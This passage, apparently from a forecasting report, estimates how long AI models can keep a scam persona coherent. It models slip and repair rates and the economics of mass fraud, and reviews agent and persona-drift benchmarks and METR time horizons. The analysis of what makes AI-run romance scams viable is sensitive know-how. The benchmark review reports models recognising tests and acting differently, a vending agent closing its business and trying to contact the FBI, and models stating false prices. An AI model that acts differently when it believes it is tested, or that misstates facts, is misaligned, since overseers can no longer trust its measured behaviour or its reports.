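A constant hazard is still a decent description of the range a test has covered, but it is a poor basis for predicting coherence at message 2,000 from 50-message conversations. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, which for conversations could be messages 100, 300 and 1,000 of the same long run. None of these studies followed a persona for weeks.

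### Adding repair

The formula from Sinha and colleagues treats every mistake as fatal. In conversation people forgive a lot, as the participants in the seven-day trial with an AI partner did. A simple model of this uses two quantities: e, the number of slips per message, and u, the share of slips left unrepaired. A slip that the victim never notices counts as repaired. The hazard is then

h = e × u

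These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured e or u in a real fraud. Suppose a model slips once every 50 messages (e = 0.02) and leaves one slip in ten unrepaired (u = 0.1). The hazard is 0.002 and L50 is about 347 messages, or 9 days at 40 messages a day. If the model slips just as often but leaves only one slip in 50 unrepaired (u = 0.02), the hazard is 0.0004 and L50 is about 1,733 messages, or 43 days. The model's memory hasn't improved, so a benchmark that only counted contradictions would miss the change.

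In the second case, however, the victim must overlook or excuse about 34 slips for the conversation to reach message 1,733. In the first case, a conversation that reaches message 347 will have had about six. The thirtieth excuse is unlikely to work as well as the first. If u instead starts at 0.02 and rises by one percentage point with each slip, L50 drops from 1,733 messages to a little over 500, or about 13 days. Repair can therefore extend a con considerably, but for very long ones the number of slips probably matters more than h = e × u implies.

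### How much failure a fraudster can accept

A fraudster who runs thousands of conversations at almost no cost may not care about L50. If one success earns enough to cover nine failures, the relevant length is L10. In the first illustrative case, L10 is about 1,150 messages, or 29 days. In the invented con described earlier, the longest stretch handled by a single worker was 750 messages, and 22% of conversations would survive that long. Fewer than 1 in 200 would survive all 2,700 messages without a handover.

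An attacker with only one target, like whoever was behind Jia Tan's work on XZ Utils, can't start again with 1,000 others. For such an attacker, the relevant figure might be L90, the length at which 90% of conversations are still coherent. With a constant hazard of 0.002, L90 is 53 messages.

The rule L(t) ≥ m is therefore incomplete until the forecaster specifies which L to use. If coherence length doubled every six months, L10 would reach any given m about ten months before L50 did. The gap depends on the shape of the hazard. In the table below, L50 is 347 messages in every row, and the other lengths follow from the Weibull curve.

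| Hazard during the conversation (illustrative) | L90 | L50 | L10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 15 | 347 | 2,560 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 53 | 347 | 1,150 |
| Rises (k = 2) | 135 | 347 | 630 |

At 40 messages a day, L10 could be anywhere from 16 to 64 days. A test that reports only L50 doesn't show how a mass scammer's prospects differ across these three cases. Ord gives a similar warning about very reliable agents. Under the Weibull curve, the length at which they succeed 99% of the time is a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and the data don't clearly favour either curve.

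L10 also leaves out the risk that each failed conversation may alert a victim or a platform. Suppose one account runs 20 conversations, 18 of them break down, and each person in those 18 has a 5% chance of reporting the account. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. If the platform closes the account after a single report, before anyone has paid, the two good conversations usually end with it. On average 0.8 of the 20 would survive, or 4% instead of 10%. A fraudster could spread the conversations over more accounts, but accounts cost money. Accepting 90% failure is therefore more realistic where people rarely report or platforms are slow to act.

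### The model and its scaffold

A scaffold can save the facts of the persona and the victim's disclosures and put them in front of the model before each reply, so the model doesn't have to find them in a correspondence of several hundred messages. If this reduces slips from one in 50 messages to one in 200 while u stays at 0.1, L50 rises from 347 messages to 1,386, or 35 days.

Experiments with simpler aids support the idea, though not those numbers. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal to the model twice during a conversation and measured drift as divergence from a stronger model. For the smallest Llama model they tested, this lowered the level at which drift settled from 20.4 to 17.6. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old history made models less likely to build on their own mistakes. When Zhao gave the model steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step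 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

The new task in that last experiment started from a correct value, and this condition is important. A scaffold that summarises a conversation after a slip may include the slip in the summary, and every later reply will then rely on it. The stock-trading agents picked up drift from a weaker predecessor, which suggests that a fresh model won't necessarily correct the error.

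Scaffolds can also differ greatly in cost. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 tasks that required it to watch a website for 40 minutes and act when something happened. With a tool that let it sleep for a set time between checks, it completed 56% of the tasks at $4.65 each. With a tool that woke it when the page changed, it completed 69% at $0.48 each. A romance scam also involves a lot of waiting, so the software around the model could affect both how long a con lasts and whether it is worth running.

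Coherence length depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a forecaster tracking whether models are improving has to use the same scaffold for every release. To estimate what criminals could do, the forecaster needs to use the best scaffold available at each date, and the resulting measurements may jump in a month when no new model comes out.

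## Testing how long models stay coherent

No published test seems to run a persona until its first unrepaired slip and count the messages. Some existing tests have a model run a simulated business, which mostly shows whether it remembers what it has done and keeps pursuing its goal. Others check whether a model's character changes during a conversation. A forecaster has to estimate L by combining results from these tests, which so far suggest very different lengths.

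### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench, from February 2025, is mainly of historical interest now, but it came closer than its successors to measuring a coherence length. Backlund and Petersson, of Andon Labs, gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. It could save notes, but its context otherwise held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Each step was easy, but every model lost coherence in some runs.

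The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. That run began to fail when the model believed its orders had arrived before they had, and so didn't stock the machine. It then decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

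Backlund and Petersson also recorded how long each model kept selling. On average, sales stopped after 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 for o3-mini, 65 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are probably the closest published figures to coherence lengths for agents. The person's figure of 67 days is a minimum, because the person was still selling when the five-hour session ended. It therefore doesn't show that the person did worse than GPT-4o mini, which had a figure of 71 days but typically stopped selling about three quarters of the way through its run.

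Andon Labs has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a run covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, including the model's calls to its tools. Suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs (September 2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, lists GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The company calculates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

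According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deteriorating. Their runs are therefore censored, meaning they end before any loss of coherence is observed. So with a scaffold that keeps notes, the best models can pursue a simple goal for at least 3,000 messages, more than the 2,700 in the hypothetical con.

The differences between the leading models must therefore come mostly from something other than coherence. These models also all get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. A model that learns to haggle will earn more even if it stays coherent no longer than before.

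Many factual errors also don't show up in the scores. Andon Labs says that "Models misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Nearly every such error counts as repaired because a vending business can survive a misremembered price, but a victim may not overlook the wrong name for Ella's sister.

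Memory matters more in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which has a model run a simulated start-up for one year. The model starts with $200,000 and must choose contracts, assign employees and meet the payroll. It sees only the last 20 turns and a scratchpad, so it loses anything older that it hasn't written down. About a third of the work comes from clients who secretly increase the workload once the model has accepted a job, and the model can identify them only from its own record of failures.

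He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, but seven models finished with less than they started with. How much a model used the scratchpad was the best predictor of success. In two thirds of the runs, the model never wrote down which clients to avoid, and bad clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies.

A con artist also has to notice which details will matter later and save them. Scam compounds have their workers do this by filling in a file on the victim. But He and colleagues also saw failures that had little to do with memory. Some models gave jobs to employees who were bad at them, or took on too many jobs at once.

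*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for 365 days, using data on 98,843 real products. An order ties up the shop's cash immediately, but refunds and bad reviews arrive later, so the model has to connect them with an earlier choice. The researchers tested eight models three times with each of two scaffolds, making 48 runs. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with a scaffold called Hermes that provides memory and planning tools, achieved 27.3% of the average result of three people with no e-commerce experience.

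With a simpler scaffold, the same model earned about a third as much. Across all eight models, Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average, although Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with it.

Shi and colleagues also tried to measure persistence separately from money. The model had two chances to act each day. For every 30-day period in the run, they calculated the share of these chances in which the model used at least one tool, and they reported the lowest share. A model that used no tools for 30 days would score zero. The people scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% with the simpler scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored 22.2% in the combination that earned the most.

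A fixed script with no language model scored 100% on the same measure and earned more than six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The script can't lose track of its goal, because it checks the shop every day and follows the same rules. The models that earned less seem to have acted inconsistently or made bad decisions, but their earnings alone don't show which. Persistence is no better a measure of coherence, because a shop that is running well may need little attention.

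All of these simulations compress time. Andon Labs has begun a real-time test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems think up businesses, run them for real customers and try to out-earn one another. Early results are modest; one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. If the businesses last for months, the test could show how models cope with real calendar time, but profit will depend on more than coherence.

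### The probe method

Most researchers who study personas ask the model questions outside the main conversation and check whether its answers change. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2024 and found significant drift within eight rounds. Ko and Geiping (2026) note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that the conversations were LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. That model is several generations old, so the eight-round figure has little bearing on current models, but researchers still use the method.

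Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted it roughly as follows:

1. Before the conversation starts, the researcher gives the model its persona and asks a fixed set of questions, such as what the persona is worried about. The answers are the baseline, A(0).
2. The conversation runs to turn t.
3. The researcher asks the same questions again and saves the new answers, A(t).
4. A separate program, E, turns each answer into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
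5. The drift at turn t is the distance between the two lists, and repeating steps 2 to 4 at later turns gives a curve.

The formula for the distance is

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. If the answers are identical, the cosine is 1 and the drift is 0.

Test questions could disturb the conversation, for example by reminding the model of its persona. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the conversation at the chosen point, asking the question only in the copy, and then discarding the copy and continuing the original.

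For fraud, the formula can miss contradictions that a victim would notice. Suppose Ella's baseline answer is "I have a sister called Mia" and her answer at turn 200 is "I have a brother called Max". The distance between them would probably be small because the sentences are so alike, but the victim would notice the change at once. If Ella repeated the baseline facts in a more formal tone, the distance might be larger and the victim might not care. There is also no agreed level of drift at which a persona counts as broken, so the curve doesn't give the number of messages a persona lasts.

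Direct questions may also be too easy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stayed in persona when questioned directly but drifted from it in open conversation. In such cases, the probe would show an intact persona despite the drift in conversation.

### What happens to personas

The longest test of assigned characters is still the one by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that personas faded over more than 100 rounds. The personas faded more when the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon, than when the user interviewed the character about itself, for example by asking what its favourite book was. Even the longest dialogue filled less than three quarters of the model's context window, so lack of space did not cause the fading.

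Most of a romance scam is more like the interview, because the victim keeps asking about the persona's life and each question reinforces the persona. The model may drift out of character later, when the conversation turns to how to install a trading app.

The users in this experiment followed a prepared list of questions, so they never returned to an earlier answer. The test could show a model playing a vampire starting to sound like a helpful assistant, but it couldn't show a user catching the model in a contradiction. The researchers also found that models became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the persona faded. A scammer's model that drifted back to its default tone might therefore also start refusing requests.

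In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models drift away from the default assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. One direction in that activity separated the assistant from characters such as ghosts and bards. The researchers then gave the models no role and had other AI systems, posing as users, talk to them for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

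The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore seemed to depend more on what the user had just said than on where the model had been before. If the same is true of assigned personas, the number of messages is a poor unit for measuring coherence length.

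Romance scams involve a lot of emotional disclosure, which pushed models away from the assistant persona in this study. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models given other personas drifted back towards it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a conversation of 2,000 messages, since both experiments were much shorter.

Ding and colleagues used much longer material, taken from 57 real coding sessions that volunteers had donated. They tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, stopping at 12 points to ask questions such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model tends to reply that it has no preferences. After hours of debugging, it might simply choose Python. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). To separate the effect of the session from that of sheer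 length, the researchers repeated the test with meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = score after filler text − score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.3 points for 17 of the 23 models. Across the 57 sessions, it was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Coding tools summarise the history when it gets too long. The average change over 169 such summaries was only −0.03, so there was little sign that they reset the model or made things worse.

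In the main comparison, each of the 23 models read a history truncated to about 30,000 characters at each point in a 9,643-step session, although a check with full histories showed the same pattern. The session came from Claude, so most of the models were continuing a conversation that another model had started. How much each model would drift over a long session of its own remains untested.

A model that says it likes Python hasn't contradicted itself unless it said something different earlier. This kind of drift is a change of manner, whereas the slips that endanger a con are mostly factual. Abdulhai and colleagues' check compares every line with all the earlier ones, so it is better suited to finding factual slips.

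In September 2026, Leins and colleagues published a comparison of remedies for drift. They had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, AI judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any remedy, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Two of the models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so rapid drift is not limited to old or small models.

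A short reminder to stay in character slowed the later part of the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35% to 38%. The most effective remedy, an instruction written by another model to correct whichever traits had faded, slowed the decline by 87%, but none of the remedies stopped it.

A con run at 40 messages a day would pass 28 messages on its first day. However, a model playing a distracted student can seem less distracted by the end of a chat without saying anything false, and perhaps anyone describing a school day would tell the most chaotic stories first. The result is therefore better evidence that personas lose their distinctive traits than that they become inconsistent. Models can keep a goal for thousands of messages but lose a character's distinctive traits within a couple of dozen. Nobody has measured how long they can keep a backstory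 consistent when talking to an attentive person.

### Judges, partners and models that recognise the test

Counting failures in thousands of messages by hand takes a lot of work, so most of the conversation tests rely on AI judges. Ding and colleagues compared judges from five model families and found that some judges' scores showed drift on average, while others showed the reverse. The combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more, and all five rated Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. AI judges may therefore be good enough to rank models, but they disagree on absolute values, and a coherence length is an absolute value.

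The four judges in the ADHD study were the same four models that played the student. They agreed almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). Their agreement shows that the ratings are repeatable, but a human friend might have seen something different.

The other party in the conversation is often an AI, which can also cause drift. When Ko and Geiping had models debate each other for 20 turns, each pair of identical models settled into a style typical of that model. In mixed pairs, the models shifted each other towards their own styles. Claude Haiku had a strong influence, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. Luo and Laban describe a related failure, "echoing", in which one model gradually begins to mirror the other. They eliminated it by changing how the software labelled who had said what, which suggests that some apparent model weaknesses are faults in the test's scaffold.

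Recent models complicate these tests by recognising that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, describes how the model recalled reading the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. This behaviour was bad for the business but hardly a loss of coherence, since the model kept questioning all year whether it was in a test.

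Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's own audits, which look for cases in which a model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. Such cases appeared in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5 and 43% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. These audits aren't business simulations, but a forecaster who compares an older model with a newer one on any simulated task may partly be comparing how often they treat the task as a test.

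### Whether any test gives a series over time

To extrapolate L(t), a forecaster needs the same measurement for several generations of models. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest, with 63 models on its leaderboard. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record and found that the best score rises by $822 a month. The line accounts for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). The research group Epoch AI also lists the scores on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, but it takes them from the same leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

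The fit is good partly because the company plotted only record scores, which can only go up. Among the models left out, Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. The difference between the two Opus models might be chance, since it is smaller than the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone, but Fable 5.1's score is harder to attribute to chance.

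More fundamentally, there is no way to convert dollars into the number of messages over which a model stays coherent. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, but the older model could have lost coherence or just traded badly. Coherence may well have driven much of the early improvement, but it can't explain much of the recent improvement if the best models already stay coherent for the whole year. The slope of $822 a month therefore reflects at least coherence and trading skill, in proportions that have probably changed over time.

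The persona studies are even harder to link, because nearly every one has its own characters, questions and scale. ContextEcho is a partial exception. In its original comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. If the two sets of results are comparable, the Opus models have become less stable in manner while becoming much better at running a business. An index of coherence could therefore rise or fall depending on which tests it included.

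| Test | What has to stay consistent | Length | Models | Main result | Series across generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson) | Goal, memory | Up to 2,000 messages | 9 | Sales stopped after 8 to 102 days on average | No, the company has retired it |
| Vending-Bench 2 (Andon Labs) | Goal, memory | 3,000–6,000 messages | 63 | Best balance $15,515 | Yes, but in dollars |
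| YC-Bench (He and colleagues) | Goal, memory through notes | One simulated year, 20 turns visible | 12 | 5 models made a profit | No |
| MerchantBench (Shi and colleagues) | Goal, memory | 365 simulated days | 8 | Best reached 27.3% of the human average | No |
| Self-chat (Kenneth Li and colleagues) | Instructions | 8 rounds | LLaMA-2-70B | Significant drift | No |
| Persistent Personas (Luz de Araujo and colleagues) | Assigned character | More than 100 rounds | 7 | Characters faded towards the default | No |
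| Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Default character | Up to 15 turns | 3 | Drift in therapy and philosophy, little in coding | No |
| ContextEcho (Ding and colleagues) | Default manner | Sessions of up to 9,643 steps | 23, plus later additions | Gap of at least 0.3 for 17 models | Partly, but its size depends on the judge |
| ADHD student (Leins and colleagues) | Assigned traits | 28 messages | 4 | Visible symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 | No |

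Andon Labs could probably produce a better series from records it already has. For each run of Vending-Bench 2, it could report the day of the last sale, as Backlund and Petersson did in 2025, and the first message in which the model got one of its own past prices wrong. The first number would be censored for most of the latest models, but the second might not be. Five runs per model is too few for a precise L50, but more would be costly. Andon Labs reports fees of $104 per simulated year with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

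Tracking how long successive models can maintain a persona would require new experiments. Researchers would have to give old and new models the same persona, scaffold and conversation partner, and return to the same facts at the same points in each conversation. They would also have to test the older models before developers withdraw them.

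## Coherence length compared with task time horizons

METR has applied its time horizon measure to successive generations of models since 2019, and none of the persona studies offers a comparable series. The time horizon could substitute for coherence length if AI that can do work that takes a person a week can also keep up a false identity for a week. Whether it can depends on what METR counts as a task and whether a con fits that definition.

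### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. If nobody finishes a task, or nobody tries it, a researcher estimates how long it would take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates:

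P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the measure that METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The same curve gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability p:

length at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

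For 80% reliability, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR put h, the 50% horizon, at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it first listed in February 2026. With a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. A forecaster who quotes "the time horizon" without giving the reliability could be off by a factor of ten.

At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If long cons were similar, a fraudster who failed with one sort of victim couldn't count on succeeding by trying the same sort again.

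Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have done better, because the curve would have dropped more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published would have cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. When METR released this version, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates. METR expects four in five such estimates to be within a factor of four of the true length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If time horizons double every four months, going from the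 bottom of that interval to the top takes about 15 months.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's first set of tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% when the tasks changed, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

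### The November 2026 figures

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

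METR also added tasks that a program can't score. It asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff might use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress in designing evaluations, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to show a trend.

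Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason for the gap. Developers have improved coding and maths through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Success in a romance-baiting scam is clear, because the victim either pays or doesn't, but the result takes weeks or months to arrive, and individual messages can't be scored when the model sends them. Skill at long cons may therefore improve more slowly than METR's main trend suggests, although models could still learn much of what they need from ordinary conversation.

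Data from inside the AI companies suggest much shorter horizons in everyday work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) described where the company's coding agents remain uneven. The agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two announcements are compatible, since a model may be able to do a well-specified three-day task and still fail at about half of the three-hour tasks that researchers actually give it.

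In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam compared these data with METR's trend. He put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Naam used for the Google figure, also found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and reported that people remained involved.

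Naam's ratios are less solid than they look. He compared observed results with horizons that he had reconstructed from a general capability index, and METR had not measured those horizons directly. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain easily, and other evidence agrees with it. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

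OpenAI's figures are also consistent with each other. With a β of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, which roughly matches a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. A forecaster therefore has two candidates for the current 50% horizon, about 40 hours on METR's tasks and about 2.7 hours on the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate. A con is probably closer to the second, because it involves a person who can change the subject, ask for a video call or stop replying.

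### One long task or thousands of short ones

METR does not count easily divided work as one task, so a con could count as one long task or thousands of short ones. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Some replies in a con also depend on earlier events. If the victim writes "you sound like you did that night in March", only someone who knows about that night can answer.

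METR's definition of human time could be used to measure how much a reply depends on the history. METR times professionals who come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A worker who has been writing as Ella for two months needs perhaps a minute to write the next reply. A newcomer who takes over after 2,000 messages would have to read them first, which takes 2.8 hours at five seconds each. With a good page of notes, the newcomer might need five minutes. So the same reply could be a one-minute, five-minute or three-hour task, depending on who writes it and what records they have.

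Researchers could test this without running a scam. They could take a long, harmless role-play and show it to people who have never seen it, stopping at message 100, 500 or 2,000, with or without notes. They could then measure how long each person takes to write a reply that doesn't contradict anything. If the time with notes barely rises as the conversation gets longer, the conversation is a series of short tasks. If it keeps rising, the history matters in ways the notes don't capture.

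The answer makes a large difference to the forecast. The table below counts the hypothetical 2,700-message con in four ways, assuming one minute of human work per message, and compares each count with the two current horizons.

| What counts as the task | Human time | When METR's 50% horizon reached it | Within OpenAI's real-work horizon of about 2.7 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, written by someone who knows the history | 1 minute | By 2023 (GPT-4, 3.5 minutes) | Yes |
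| One reply, written by a newcomer who reads 2,000 messages first | 2.8 hours | By August 2025 (GPT-5, 3.6 hours) | Borderline |
| The longest stretch one worker handles, 750 messages | 12.5 hours | About February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours) | No, 4.6 times too long |
| The whole con | 45 hours | About November 2026 (a work week) | No, 17 times too long |

The dates run from 2023 to the end of 2026 on METR's tasks alone. If a one-minute horizon were enough, and nothing else prevented it, syndicates could have handed the Line to AI in 2023. Gressel and colleagues knew of no operation that had done so by 2025. Either the task is longer than a single reply, or something other than the horizon, such as the low cost of trafficked labour, stopped the syndicates.

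The first row also doesn't account for reliability. A model that can write one acceptable reply may not be able to write 2,700 in a row. If a single slip ends the attempt, the model would need to get 99.974% of its replies right to have an even chance of completing them all. Under METR's formula with a β of 0.6, a model that reliable at one-minute tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 16,000 hours, or eight working years. If the model repairs nine slips in ten, the required horizon falls to about 345 hours. If the victim instead overlooks or excuses 49 slips in 50, it falls to 23 hours, which the best models have already passed.

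Those three numbers are not a sound basis for a forecast. METR declines to publish horizons even at 99% reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few broken ones. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the required horizon depends on repair. The horizon changes by a factor of almost 700 with the share of slips that the victim forgives, and METR's tasks can't measure that share because they contain no victims.

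A long job split into short ones may still be harder than doing the short jobs separately. Zhao found that the opening steps of a chain of calculations went worse when the chain was longer, even when the steps didn't depend on one another. Each reply in a chat is a separate request to the model, which should help, but each request also contains everything that came before it unless the scaffold trims the history.

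### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two are equally hard, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the data choose the shape:

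log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

α is the ability of the model, t is the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The only restriction on f was that longer tasks couldn't be easier on average. In a second version, they also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and related tasks to be hard or easy together.

Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Models that crossed this range seemed to make a large advance on METR's chart, but much of that apparent advance came from the scale. The new curves also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures tried, mostly because they better fitted the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.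 For the strongest models, the new and old curves were almost the same.

The flat region could matter for fraud, because writing a reply with the help of notes might take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody has estimated f for conversation, only for software tasks, but if replies behaved like those tasks, models would have progressed very quickly from managing the easy replies to managing the harder ones.

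The longest METR task in this data set takes 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the line to stay straight beyond that, and f could just as well flatten or steepen. The whole hypothetical con, at 45 hours, is beyond the range of their data. METR's November tasks include longer ones, but the human times are mostly guesses.

They also rescaled each model's general ability, α, to fit METR's scale and compared it with METR's published horizons. The match was nearly perfect (R² = 0.996), and closer than the match with their own improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general skill at software tasks, expressed in hours. If so, the time horizon is one of the simple alternatives that coherence length has to outperform, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as the same.

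Nguyen and Fithian's method could also produce a proper coherence length. They call the general idea "capability anchoring". A researcher uses the results to estimate how hard each task is and how capable each model is, works out how difficulty depends on some outside measurement, and reports the value of that measurement at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For conversations, the outside measurement could be the number of messages instead of human time, and the reported value would then be an L50.

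Researchers would first have to check whether the number of messages predicts failure at all. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relation for tasks that involve understanding video, and a study of a broad range of jobs had a similar result. If contradictions depend mainly on the user's latest message, as persona drift did for Lu and colleagues, researchers would also have to specify the kind of victim.

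### Cyber offence as a trial run

Researchers have already used time horizons to track one kind of misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates how long each would take an expert. Experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so old and new models get the same budget. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

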